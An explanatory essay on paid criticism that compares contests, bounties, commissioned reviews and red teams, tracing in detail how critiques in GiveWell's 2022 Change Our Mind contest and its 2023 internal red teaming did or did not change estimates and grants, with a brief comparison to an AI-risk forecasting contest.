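# Paid criticism in charity evaluation, science and security, compared with contests on AI risk

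## Paid criticism, and how to tell whether it changed a decision

In paid criticism, an organisation (the sponsor) offers money to people who can show where a piece of work, usually its own, is wrong. The critic is the person or team that submits a criticism. The judge, who is very often on the sponsor's staff, decides whether a criticism is right or deserves payment.

Sponsors have paid for criticism in several fields. GiveWell, a US nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, ran a contest in 2022 for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses, the spreadsheet models it uses to estimate how much good a programme does per dollar. Error bounties in science pay investigators to look for mistakes in published papers. Security bug bounties pay outsiders who find weaknesses in software before an attacker does.

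Contests on AI risk pay for arguments about when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) posed two such questions for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The first was how likely it is that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043, where AGI means roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. The second was how likely humanity is, if AGI arrives by 2070, to suffer an existential catastrophe (extinction, or something comparably final) because it loses control of such a system.

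These fields differ a good deal in how critics and sponsors can settle an argument. Someone who reports a software flaw can send the steps that trigger it, and the sponsor can repeat them. The report is therefore a checkable claim, one that both sides can test by a procedure they accept in advance. Some claims about a cost-effectiveness analysis are checkable, such as that a formula adds the wrong cells, but many rest partly on judgement. The only sure way to test a forecast of when AGI will arrive is to wait, and there is no agreed test for an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

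### Why pay for bad news

Critics do the work of finding real faults, but most of the benefit goes to other people. A health economist who spends three weeks checking a charity evaluator's spreadsheet may improve the use of millions of dollars and receive only a thank-you email. Science has the same problem. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, describes an error bounty based at the University of Bern. It argues that peer review was never designed to catch errors, that people find most errors by coincidence, and that the profession rarely rewards anyone for looking.

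A second problem is that the people best placed to know about a flaw may lose by mentioning it. The best numbers on this come from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news items per case to identify who first brought each one to light. The securities regulator accounted for 7% of cases, auditors for 10% and employees for 17%, although nobody had given employees the job. Employees come across the evidence in the course of ordinary work, so finding it takes little extra effort. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that after speaking up they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered.

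Money seems to make people more willing to reveal what they know. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in all other industries. The gap remained after controlling for differences between industries, but rewards weren't assigned at random, and healthcare may be unusual in ways the controls miss. Fraud is also a harsher setting than a contest, because the company wants the secret kept and a third party pays the reward. The comparison supports a fairly modest conclusion about invited criticism, which is that people with awkward knowledge respond to payment, and that without it they often have good reason to stay silent.

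### Four ways to buy criticism

An open contest is a call for criticism with a deadline and a fixed set of prizes for the best entries. A bounty is a payment for each accepted finding, usually larger for more serious ones. In a commissioned review, the sponsor hires particular outsiders to examine a piece of work. A red team is a group assigned to look for faults in its own organisation's work or product. The table shows how these arrangements typically differ on four features.

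| Arrangement | Open to criticism | Who judges | What triggers payment | What the sponsor must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Whatever the rules admit, up to a deadline | The sponsor's staff, or a panel the sponsor picks | A place among the best entries | Announce the winners and pay them; more only if the rules promise it |
| Bounty | Listed systems or papers, often with no closing date | The sponsor's staff or an intermediary | Each accepted finding | Answer the critic and, normally, repair the fault |
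| Commissioned review | The work named in the contract | The sponsor, on reading the review | Doing the job, whatever the reviewer finds | Whatever the contract says, which may be nothing |
| Red team | Plans, products or assumptions that managers assign | The managers who own the decision | Nothing beyond a salary | Whatever internal rules require |

GiveWell (2022) admitted only critiques of its existing analyses, asked that each imply a change of roughly 10% or more in a programme's estimated cost-effectiveness, and ruled out suggestions of new programmes and arguments based only on intuition. Arjmand, who worked on special projects at GiveWell, explained to a reader that staff had time to evaluate such entries and that the entries could still affect funding decisions due at the end of that year. Both reasons seem sound, but the rules left no way to enter the criticism that GiveWell's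 whole method is mistaken.

Sponsors have mostly judged entries themselves. A GiveWell researcher with experience of the analyses reviewed each entry. In the AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy gave 67% of the weight to whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and 33% to whether it clarified the concepts involved. One reader asked for a broader panel, arguing that the sponsor's circle held strong and niche views about AI. The Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had planned to have an outside company select a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to judge part of its own AI prize.

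Payment rules shape what critics look for. A contest pays for rank, so a critic with a correct but small point may not enter. A bounty pays for small points too. A commissioned reviewer earns the same fee whatever they find, which removes the temptation to exaggerate but also some of the reason to look hard for errors. Real schemes mix these rules. The Bern scheme falls somewhere between a bounty and a commissioned review. According to its project description, *ERROR*, investigators receive a base rate plus an amount that rises with the severity of what they find, and the organisers choose both the papers and suitable investigators.

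Security has the most developed rules on what happens after criticism is submitted. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020), a briefing on US federal policy, distinguishes bug bounties from open programmes that accept reports without necessarily paying, and from penetration testing, in which an agency hires researchers to attack its systems (a commissioned review, in the terms above). The policy requires agencies to state which systems researchers may test, promise not to sue those who act in good faith, pass each report to the system's owner and give the researcher timely feedback. Agencies must also report regularly on what became of submissions. Under the Bern scheme, authors are asked to consent beforehand and to commit to appropriate action if the reviewers recommend it. GiveWell promised to read every entry and publish full responses to the winner and runner-up,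 but did not commit to changing anything.

Sponsors usually have weaker formal obligations to red teams than to other paid critics. A Wired-Gov notice (2026) for the UK defence ministry's red teaming handbook describes the practice as independent challenge to an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. Independence is hard to guarantee when the red team and the people it challenges share a manager, though an internal team can see drafts and private data that outside critics will not.

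### Five steps from a reply to a better decision

A criticism can have effects of very different sizes, and sponsors tend to describe them all as "influence". Five steps keep them apart:

1. The sponsor acknowledged the criticism.
2. The sponsor investigated it.
3. The sponsor revised an estimate or a text.
4. The sponsor changed a decision.
5. A later check showed that the change was right.

An invented foundation gives reading glasses to farm workers. Each pair costs $6 to deliver, and the foundation assumes that a pair lasts four years, so a year of clear sight costs $1.50. The foundation funds nothing that costs more than $2 per year of clear sight. An optician writes that glasses last about two years in dusty fields. The foundation thanks the optician on its website (step one), then phones 200 past recipients and finds that the optician is right (step two). It corrects its spreadsheet,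 which doubles the estimated cost to $3 (step three). The board's published minutes for June record that it had planned to renew a $400,000 grant for glasses, but because of the optician's letter it will fund cataract surgery instead, at an estimated $1.80 per year of clear sight (step four). Two years later, an independent survey confirms both figures, so the money did more good paying for surgery than it would have done paying for glasses (step five).

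If the foundation's limit had been $4, the same correct letter would have doubled the estimate without moving any money. Real sponsors have thresholds too. In a reply to readers of *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022), a GiveWell staff member explained that its starting point for funding was a bar of ten times the cost-effectiveness of unconditional cash transfers. A critique that lowers a programme's estimate from 20 times to 17 leaves it well above that bar. The critique might still shift money between programmes if funds are short, but someone has to show that it did.

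The fourth step also requires evidence that the criticism caused the change. A decision change counts as documented only if, according to a dated public record, the decision would have been different without the criticism. A few entrants in GiveWell's contest criticized the mortality calculation in its model of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets. Arjmand wrote that the calculation was badly structured, but that the entrants had not identified the precise problem and that GiveWell had fixed it in an unpublished version several months earlier. An outsider who compared the published spreadsheets from before and after the contest would have wrongly credited the entrants.

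### Prizes, entries and praise

Sponsors usually report what is easy to count. GiveWell received 49 entries that met its rules and gave all of them prizes: two first prizes, eight honorable mentions and 39 participation prizes of $500. Payment therefore shows only that an entry was eligible. Arjmand wrote that GiveWell did not agree with every critique in even the top entries and was still deciding which to adopt.

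Judges of arguments about AI have a further reason to reward work that doesn't change their plans. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft explained that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, since a clear argument is easier for others to engage with. That is a defensible way to award prizes, but it means an entry can win first prize without changing any judge's view. Conversely, prizes can go unpaid for reasons unrelated to the quality of the entries. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's prizes became very unlikely to be paid.

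A large number of entries may even be slight evidence against a contest's influence. *Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) examined how organisations filter suggestions from outsiders. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, the data cover 922 organisations and more than 105,000 suggestions. The more suggestions an organisation received, the more it favoured familiar ones, plausibly because busy staff deal first with whatever is easiest to act on. Most of those suggestions were probably not attacks on the organisation's central beliefs, and a contest with 49 entries is small by comparison. Still, a sponsor who wants to hear something unfamiliar has no reason to treat a large number of entries as success.

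### Missing records and flattering ones

Often there is no record of whether a criticism changed a decision, and the lack of one is weak evidence that it didn't. GiveWell warned entrants that it lacked the staff to answer everyone in full, so someone may have read an unanswered entry carefully. A company may keep quiet about a flaw it has fixed, and a grantmaker may drop a grant that it never announced. Some effects are too diffuse to record. Arjmand noted that a problem the staff already know about can move up their list of priorities when outsiders flag it. Such cases should be recorded as "unknown", rather than counted as having had no effect or assumed to have had one.

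A sponsor's own account of its open-mindedness needs more careful reading, because it can improve the sponsor's reputation. When Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its plans for an AI contest, it wrote that it wanted to continually test its arguments and praised openness to criticism. The statement may be sincere, but it describes an intention, and readers cannot tell from it which arguments, if any, Open Philanthropy gave up.

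Even a sincere account would not settle the matter, because people remember their old opinions badly. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students to rate on a nine-point scale whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. In the first of two experiments, 128 of them returned 7 to 11 weeks later, read a one-sided text for or against, gave their current belief and tried to recall their original one. Students who read a text against their own view were more likely to change it, and they tended to remember their original belief as closer to their current one than it had been.

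The finding comes from undergraduates with loosely held views on spanking, and may not apply to professional grantmakers with published views on AI. If it does, judges with this bias would underrate how far an essay had moved them, while the wish to look open-minded would lead them to overstate it. Nobody can tell from a retrospective account which error is larger. A dated record addresses both errors if it includes the estimate, probability or planned grant as it stood before the criticism arrived, the date of the criticism, the revised version, and the sponsor's stated reason for the difference.

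## GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and what followed

GiveWell publishes its estimates, its reasons for many grants and a dated log of changes to its models, so outsiders can trace the effects of a criticism unusually far. Four criticisms from 2022 can be traced this way. They led GiveWell to cut one estimate by about 10% and change some of its plans for reporting uncertainty, but the published records don't clearly show that it made, refused or resized any grant because of them.

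### A narrow brief and 100 suggestions

GiveWell had confined entrants to its existing cost-effectiveness analyses partly so that it could still use their criticisms in that year's funding decisions. Arjmand explained that GiveWell vets its allocations so heavily that a proposal for a wholly new approach would be unlikely to influence them that late in the year. He was replying to a member of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that wants funders to compare charities by their effect on people's self-reported wellbeing. The rules excluded that criticism because it challenges GiveWell's whole way of measuring charities' impact. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* (2022), an essay arguing for wellbeing measures won $500 in a different contest, run by Open Philanthropy.

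The judges applied the limit loosely. Two of the eight honorable mentions went to critiques of GiveWell's moral weights, the numbers it uses to compare outcomes such as saving a life and raising an income. Another went to a team that criticized both GiveWell's overall methodology and its vitamin A analysis.

The narrow rules did little to speed up GiveWell's revisions. GiveWell opened the contest in September 2022 and named the winners in December, when it was still working out which critiques to build into its models. Some entries may have influenced individual staff before then, but most formal revisions were not ready in time for the year-end decisions that had justified the limit.

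The researcher who reviewed the 49 entries split them into 100 suggestions. GiveWell logged these on a dashboard, noting for each whether it planned more work and how urgent that work was. Some entrants had proposed things GiveWell already did, because they had missed a calculation in another spreadsheet or behind an unclear label. GiveWell took this as a sign that it explained its work badly.

GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honorable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500, which came to $99,500, or just under $1,000 per suggestion. It also paid $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for an earlier critique that had helped inspire the contest, bringing the total to $119,500.

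| Criticism | Effect GiveWell expected in December 2022 | What GiveWell did | Furthest step on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of deworming fade | Estimate falls by 10–30% | Cut its estimates by 10–12% | Three: revised an estimate |
| The water chlorination analysis has several faults | Estimate changes by 5–10% | Said it would probably revise the model | Two: investigated; the rest is unknown |
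| The analyses ignore uncertainty | Too early to say | Adopted sensitivity checks, rejected the proposed decision rule | Three: revised its reports, in part |
| Iron fortification in India is worth less than GiveWell thinks | Little change | Consulted experts, kept its estimate | Two: investigated |

### Deworming: the critique that came before the prizes

Deworming programmes give children cheap drugs against parasitic worms. GiveWell's case for them rests mostly on a randomised trial in Kenya. Researchers surveyed the trial's participants again about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. GiveWell averaged the results of the three surveys and assumed that the gain in income did not fade over 40 years of working life.

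In July 2022 Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute published an attempt to replicate that analysis, though nobody had yet offered a prize for such work. They found that the measured gains shrank by about 12% a year. They calculated that accounting for this decline would reduce the total benefit by 60% and push nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended below its funding bar of ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, or 10x.

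Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that GiveWell had given fading too little weight, but thought the Happier Lives Institute had exaggerated its effect by starting the decline from the average of the three surveys. If gains of 3, 2 and 1 average 2, someone who believes in the decline should start at 3. Cohen also thought the decline might be noise. Finally, GiveWell already discounted the trial's result by 87% because it looked implausibly large, and a smaller result would call for a milder discount. In February 2023 the institute added a note to its critique calling the higher starting point reasonable, and accepted a reduction of 10–30% instead of 60–70%.

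The final figure turned on two judgements. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, first marked down each survey's result separately. The raw gains at 10, 15 and 20 years were 0.23, 0.19 and 0.07 in log units (0.07 is a rise of about 7%), and after Cohen's discounts they became 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. That much gentler decline gave a lifetime benefit of 0.093, compared with 0.115 if the gains stayed constant. Cohen then put 50% weight on each possibility, which gives 0.104, about 10% below the old figure. Full weight on fading would have meant a cut of about 19%. To choose the weights, Cohen looked quickly at ten studies of other childhood conditions and programmes. Three suggested fading effects, two suggested growing effects and five were mixed. (Cohen had first counted one of the mixed studies as showing growth, and later corrected it.)

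Anyone could check the critics' original point by comparing the flat line in the model with the falling numbers in the data. There was no similar check for how much weight to give the fall, so GiveWell used its judgement.

GiveWell (2023) recorded the adjustment in its changelog for April 3 and credited the Happier Lives Institute. The change cut GiveWell's deworming estimates by 10–12%.

The evidence that the critique moved money is much weaker. GiveWell's figure of $2–8 million comes from Cohen's calculation that if GiveWell had made the change in 2019, when the 20-year results came out, it would have recommended that much less for deworming, out of $55 million. Those grants had already gone out, so the figure doesn't measure money the critique redirected. The actual cut was also at the bottom of the predicted range, so the lower end of the dollar range seems more likely.

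Readers asked what the change meant for future grants. Miranda Kaplan, of GiveWell's communications staff, replied that it made no decisive difference for most locations, but that a few had dropped below the 10x bar. Her example was the programme in Lagos, Nigeria, which fell from 9.9x to 8.9x, although it was already just below the bar before the change.

GiveWell's grant documents make even Lagos a doubtful case. In January 2023 GiveWell made a $5.2 million grant to Deworm the World, a programme of the nonprofit Evidence Action, using estimates that already included the adjustment. GiveWell explained in *Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative* (2023) that Lagos was at 9x and would still get $60,000 because 9x was near the bar. It also gave about $1 million to a province of Pakistan that was at 7x. Because GiveWell applies the bar this flexibly, a 10% change in an estimate can easily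 leave a grant unchanged.

GiveWell dropped Lagos in March 2024. In *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024), it explained that Lagos had fewer worms than other Nigerian states and relatively high costs. It did not cite fading benefits, although the adjustment for them may have helped keep Lagos under the bar, since 9x would have been about 10x without it.

In May 2025 GiveWell funded a final year of deworming in Kenya and in the Pakistani province. The critics should not be credited with that decision, because GiveWell's doubts about Kenya in 2024 concerned a different assumption, that worm infections would return to their old level if treatment stopped. When Cohen wrote, researchers were running a fifth round of the Kenyan surveys, which may help clarify whether the decay adjustment was right.

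### Water: a promised revision

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present shared first place for a critique of GiveWell's analysis of programmes that chlorinate drinking water. GiveWell had recommended a $65 million grant for clean water in April 2022, according to *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions*, a post on a statistics blog.

GiveWell's first replies to the six proposals ranged from agreement to refusal. Staff thought the critics had probably found a real but small error in a formula for how other funders respond to GiveWell's grants. Staff had not noticed that they discounted future deaths differently in their vaccination analysis. They had already replaced the method for medical costs that the critics disliked, but only in an internal version. They declined to add a trial the critics wanted included, because they found its implied effect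 on deaths implausible across its entire margin of error.

A harder disagreement was about how to combine two kinds of evidence. Some trials of chlorination count child deaths directly, but deaths are rare, so the results are imprecise. GiveWell therefore capped the fall in deaths it would accept as plausible. If chlorination cuts diarrhoea by 25%, and infectious diseases cause 65% of deaths among young children, the cap is 25% of 65%, or about 16%. For one programme in Kenya, the trials suggested a 6.1% fall in deaths and the cap was 5.6%, so GiveWell used 5.6%.

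Romer and Romer Present replaced the ceiling with an average of their direct estimate, 8%, and an indirect estimate worked out from diarrhoea, 3.5%. They weighted each by its precision, which gave the indirect estimate three-quarters of the weight and produced a result of 4.6%. The blog post's author, who had worked on a meta-analysis pooling the results of the water trials, thought averaging was better in principle than an arbitrary ceiling, but found it strange to rely mostly on evidence that did not measure deaths. Equal weights would have given 5.75%, slightly more than GiveWell's own figure. The critics' improvement could therefore lower or raise the estimate depending on the weights, and no existing data could settle which weights to use. GiveWell had recommended funding for at least one more trial of chlorination and child deaths, which might eventually help.

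The chlorination model's main author replied under the post that the ceilings were not affecting GiveWell's current estimates, and that feedback from the contest would probably lead to updates. GiveWell's 2023 changelog, which runs to August, lists no change to the water model, but its entries all concern malaria, vitamin A, vaccination or deworming. GiveWell may well have recorded a water revision elsewhere, so the outcome is unknown.

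The expected change of 5–10% was at or below the contest's threshold of roughly 10%. The judges evidently rewarded careful work on a large programme even when they accepted only part of it.

### Noah Haber and the optimizer's curse

Noah Haber, who shared first place, argued that GiveWell's method of choosing programmes favours those with poor evidence. The cause is the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect in which whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

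Suppose a funder is choosing among four programmes. Programme A has excellent evidence, and the funder correctly estimates its value at 10x. Programmes B, C and D are each worth 8x, but their evidence is poor, and the funder estimates them at 4x, 8x and 12x. These errors cancel out on average, so the estimates are not systematically optimistic. Yet the funder picks D because it has the highest estimate, and gets 8x instead of the 12x it expected or the 10x it would have got from A.

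As a remedy, Haber proposed that GiveWell give each input a range and run Monte Carlo simulations, which recalculate the model many times with inputs drawn at random from those ranges. GiveWell should then rank programmes by a cautious figure from the results, such as the 20th percentile, which four-fifths of the simulated values exceed. In the example, D's cautious figure might be 8x while A's stays close to 10x, so the funder would rightly choose A.

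GiveWell replied in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. The paper accepted that the curse was a real danger, but argued that GiveWell mostly guards against it earlier, by marking down inputs it distrusts, as it did with the 87% discount on the Kenyan deworming trial. Ranking by a cautious percentile would then penalise weak evidence twice. Suppose a fifth programme, E, has an estimate of 15x based on poor evidence, and staff have already cut it to 11x, their best guess. Its cautious figure might be 7x. Under Haber's rule, the funder would choose A over E, even though its own staff believe E is better.

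The choice of rule matters a good deal. In a simplified model of a bed net programme in Uganda, GiveWell's best guess was 18x and its 25th percentile was 7x. If the bar stayed at 10x, a programme of the kind GiveWell has funded for years would fail. (GiveWell could of course lower the bar.)

GiveWell's defence works only if its discounts are about the right size, and it conceded that it could not prove this because it almost never observes the true values. It did not expect ever to learn whether Haber's approach would be better. It also found places where staff had used noisy data without any discount. To estimate how far insecticide resistance weakens bed nets, they had averaged test results that, in many countries, ranged from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. Based on these averages, GiveWell reduced its estimate of nets' effectiveness by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell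 wrote that this might have steered money away from Chad, and it planned to fix the problem. Isobel Phillips had won an honorable mention for a critique of how GiveWell modelled insecticide resistance. GiveWell acknowledged five entrants who wrote about uncertainty but not Phillips, so it is unclear whether that entry contributed to the finding.

GiveWell adopted only the reporting half of the proposal, which came from a joint first-prize entry. It said it would publish 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs and, for its top charities, run simple simulations to put a range on the final estimate. It would keep ranking programmes by its best guess, so it did not expect large shifts in its grantmaking.

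Even the reporting half was still unfinished some time after the middle of 2024, when a reader asked publicly where the ranges were. GiveWell's recent reports varied one input at a time, which shows how much each input matters but not how uncertain the final figure is. A GiveWell researcher replied that the team had run into problems with the fuller analysis and had put other publications first. The researcher agreed that the ranges should be there and promised to add them. Someone who had read only the December 2023 document would have thought the planned change was already complete.

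### Iron in India: a criticism investigated and rejected

Akash Kulgod won an honorable mention for arguing that GiveWell overrated the benefits of adding iron to wheat flour in India. GiveWell had granted about $9.5 million to Fortify Health, a nonprofit that helps Indian mills add the iron, and had estimated the programme's cost-effectiveness at 9x. Kulgod's arguments implied about 4x.

Most of the gap came from the definition of anaemia, which doctors diagnose when blood haemoglobin falls below a cutoff. The World Health Organization based its cutoffs on studies of mainly white populations in North America and Europe. Kulgod pointed to an Indian study that proposed lower cutoffs for Indian children and teenagers, which would cut the share counted as anaemic from 44% to 25%. Andrew Martin, a senior research associate at GiveWell, calculated that accepting this argument alone at face value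 would lower the estimate by 54%, from 9x to about 4x.

GiveWell reviewed the papers, spoke to three experts on iron and anaemia, and commissioned a written report from one of them, who stayed anonymous. That expert doubted that the Indian study's reference group was healthy. The researchers had excluded people who reported exposure to infection in the previous two weeks, but infections can affect haemoglobin for longer than that. Martin added that the lower cutoffs might mostly reclassify mild cases, which make up nearly half of anaemia in India but only about 5% of the disability attributed to it.

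Kulgod had also argued that infections, not a lack of iron, cause much of India's anaemia. Martin answered that this would matter only if infections caused a larger share of anaemia among the people eating Fortify Health's flour than among the people in the trials GiveWell relied on. In the published estimates, a poor diet accounted for 63% of anaemia in India and 62% in the trial countries. GiveWell did not change its own estimate.

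A sponsor can reasonably count this as a success, if the investigation could have come out the other way. Knowing whether a programme is worth 4x or 9x is useful to a funder considering further grants, even when the answer leaves its plan unchanged. There are signs that the inquiry was genuine. Martin quantified the effect the main argument would have if it were right, published the reasons for rejecting it, and said that a change in the World Health Organization's guidelines would reopen the question. However, GiveWell relied heavily on one anonymous expert, whose record and interests readers cannot check. It had not spoken to the researchers who wrote the Indian study, and Martin acknowledged that doing so might change its view. The case is good evidence that GiveWell listens to its critics, but it is not an example of criticism changing a decision, and it leaves open who was right.

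Later reviews of the iron grants might have settled that. *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash* (Senanayake, 2026) gives Fortify Health's account of how GiveWell reviewed the $8.2 million iron grant it made in 2021. GiveWell had projected 5x when it made the grant and now estimated 12x. (The 9x that Martin defended came from an intermediate version of the model.) Over three years, Fortify Health's reach had grown from about 410,000 people a month to 12 million, and its yearly cost per person had fallen from $0.86 to $0.26. GiveWell had also added benefits that its earlier model left out, such as fewer newborn deaths. The research firm IDinsight measured flour consumption at 132 grams a day, compared with the 191 GiveWell had assumed.

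These checks are useful, and the flour survey corrected a mistake, but they mostly concern how many people the programme reached, at what cost, and how much flour they ate. If the usual cutoffs overstate anaemia in India, the error grows when the programme reaches nearly 30 times as many people. Senanayake's estimate that the grant averted 780,000 person-years of anaemia also depends on the cutoff. To test Kulgod's main argument, researchers would have to find out whether Indians whose haemoglobin falls between the two cutoffs are unwell, and whether they improve on fortified flour. GiveWell has meanwhile decided to give Fortify Health another $10 million.

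### GiveWell's own prediction

In December 2022 GiveWell predicted that the contest entries might shift money between programmes but were unlikely to change which programmes were on its list of recommended charities. The prediction about the list seems to have held at first. In June 2023 GiveWell's four life-saving top charities were the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller International and New Incentives. Prize-winners had criticized its analyses of three of them. The prediction was fairly safe, since GiveWell decides who is on the list and had written the contest rules to attract adjustments to existing estimates.

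The first part is much harder to check. GiveWell put a dollar figure on only one of the four criticisms, the deworming critique. That critique was not a contest entry, and its figure described past grants. Some estimates did change a lot in 2023. That June, GiveWell changed how it calculates malaria deaths. Together with a new count of how many people sleep under each net, this raised its estimates for the Against Malaria Foundation by 4–27%. But the new calculation appears to be the mortality fix that staff had already drafted when GiveWell announced the winners.

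When GiveWell announced the prizes, it had not yet decided what to do about many of the 100 suggestions. Its later replies on uncertainty and iron cover only a small part of them, and it is unclear what happened to the rest. An outsider would need to know which suggestions GiveWell adopted, which it rejected, which it had already thought of and which it never examined to judge what the $99,500 bought.

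## GiveWell's red teaming of its own research

Eight months after it named the contest winners, GiveWell assigned its own staff to look for faults in its research. This time it forecast how much grant money the findings would affect. It later published an estimate that the exercise had led it to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to withhold about $20 million that it would otherwise have granted. Most of the $37 million went to malaria programmes in Chad. Before the exercise began, GiveWell had published a plan not to fund one of these programmes.

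### Two weeks on each charity

From August to November 2023, the red team reviewed GiveWell's research on its four top charities, which had received over $1 billion on GiveWell's recommendation. Malaria Consortium gives young children preventive medicine in the months when malaria spreads most. The Against Malaria Foundation supplies bed nets, Helen Keller International distributes vitamin A, and New Incentives pays Nigerian families to have their babies vaccinated.

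About five researchers spent two weeks full-time on each charity, or roughly 40 weeks of staff time in all. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), most of them had little experience of the programme they reviewed, so they had fewer fixed opinions about it. Five to seven colleagues who knew the programmes better answered questions and assessed the red team's arguments. One to four outside experts per charity sent written comments. The red team had a wider brief than the contest's entrants, because it could ask whether GiveWell would approach a programme differently if it were starting today.

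GiveWell classed four of the findings as mistakes that it should already have caught:

- It had underestimated how many people would get nets, vaccines or vitamin A without its charities.
- It had taken published figures on disease at face value.
- It had ignored overlaps between programmes that protect the same children.
- It had talked too little to outside experts.

Staff had known about ten further issues and set them aside. These issues included outdated assumptions about how long nets last, and a model of net campaigns that had grown to 225 lines and was hard to criticise. None of the 14 findings changed GiveWell's view that the four programmes are among the best it can fund.

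The red team also missed a problem with GiveWell's vitamin A estimate. GiveWell later received feedback that the trials behind the estimate show signs of publication bias, which arises when favourable results are more likely to be published.

### A forecast and a count

In September 2024 GiveWell predicted that acting on the findings would add $5–40 million of grants that year and remove $5–40 million, out of about $325 million. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, reports that $37 million was added and $20 million removed, out of about $340 million. Both figures fall within the forecast, but the ranges were easy to hit because the top of each was eight times the bottom. Staff had also begun acting on some findings before GiveWell made the forecast, though the largest grant in the count came three months after the forecast.

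Nobody can observe which grants GiveWell would have made without a red team, so staff estimated the red team's effect by giving it between 0% and 100% of the credit for each decision. If GiveWell turned down a $10 million grant and thought the red team deserved 70% of the credit, it counted $7 million toward that effect. The totals are therefore smaller than the grants behind them, and comparing the two shows roughly what percentages GiveWell used.

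| Decision | Full amount | Amount counted | Implied credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded malaria programmes in Chad ($29.2 million) and Helen Keller International in Cameroon ($5 million) | $34.2 million | $34 million | About 100% |
| Did not renew a net campaign in Anambra, Nigeria | $20 million | $14 million | 70% |
| Dropped a possible grant concerning HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer | $10 million | $4 million | 40% |

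The last column is based on the assumption that GiveWell counted no other grants under the same headings. These decisions account for all but about $3 million of the gain and $2 million of the loss. Staff also found four small grants, worth about $1 million in total, by talking to more outsiders.

The weights are GiveWell's opinions about its own exercise, and the estimate depends most on the highest one, the full credit given to the red team for Chad and Cameroon. If the red team deserved only half that credit, the gain would fall from $37 million to $20 million. GiveWell warned that some of the changes might have happened anyway. Its earlier plans for Chad help show whether full credit is reasonable.

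### How many children die of malaria in Chad

Few of the countries where GiveWell works register every death, so researchers estimate child deaths from surveys that ask mothers about all the children they have had, and fill the gaps with statistical models. Working out how many of those deaths malaria caused is harder, and often depends on interviewing relatives about symptoms. GiveWell had taken nearly all its figures from one source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which models deaths and illness worldwide.

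For Chad, IHME's figures implied that 0.69% of children die of malaria before the age of five. A United Nations group put the share at about 1.6%. GiveWell's *Guidance on Burden* (2025) recommends giving such sources similar weight. Their midpoint is about 1.15%, two-thirds above IHME's figure. For a December 2024 grant for nets, GiveWell first corrected the overall child death rate, also using recent surveys where it could find them, and then corrected the share of deaths due to malaria. Together the corrections raised its estimate for Chad by 72%.

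GiveWell's bar for top charities was then 8x. If a programme's benefits grow in proportion to malaria deaths, any programme rated below about 14x after a 72% increase would have been below 8x before it. GiveWell rated the places covered by the December grant at 9x to 19x, so the correction could easily have determined whether Chad qualified. Chad received $25.9 million for about 8.2 million nets. In *Against Malaria Foundation*, its published explanation of the grant, GiveWell attributed its use of several sources to the red team.

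The grant for preventive medicine was much smaller, at $3.3 million, but it is better evidence. In January 2023, seven months before the red team started, GiveWell paid for one more year of the programme in Chad. It labelled the money exit funding in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium*, the page on that grant. After revising its malaria figures, it renewed the programme instead. In June 2025 it added $10.4 million to take the medicine to 31 more health districts, as it explained in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* page for that grant, again citing the high burden of malaria. So GiveWell had a recorded plan, received a criticism, did the opposite of what it had planned and published the reason. That is a documented decision change, the fourth of the five steps. (The June 2025 grant came too late for the 2024 count.)

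There is no sign yet of the fifth step, a later check that the decision was right. GiveWell acknowledged that it does not know why the sources disagree or which to trust more. The UN figure is not always higher than IHME's. It is nearly the same for Guinea and less than half as large for Uganda. Averaging limits the damage if one source is badly wrong, but if IHME is right about Chad, GiveWell has moved $29 million towards programmes that save fewer lives than it thinks. In December 2024, Cohen's *Research I'd like to see* asked outside researchers to help work out which sources to believe.

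The decision on Anambra is harder to check. In 2021, GiveWell gave Malaria Consortium $27.7 million for nets in two Nigerian states, Ondo and Anambra. In August 2024 it renewed the Ondo campaign for $13 million, describing malaria there as relatively common. It did not renew the Anambra campaign, because it had concluded its estimate of malaria there was too high. Treating the two states differently fits that explanation, but by December 2025 GiveWell had still not published the analysis behind it.

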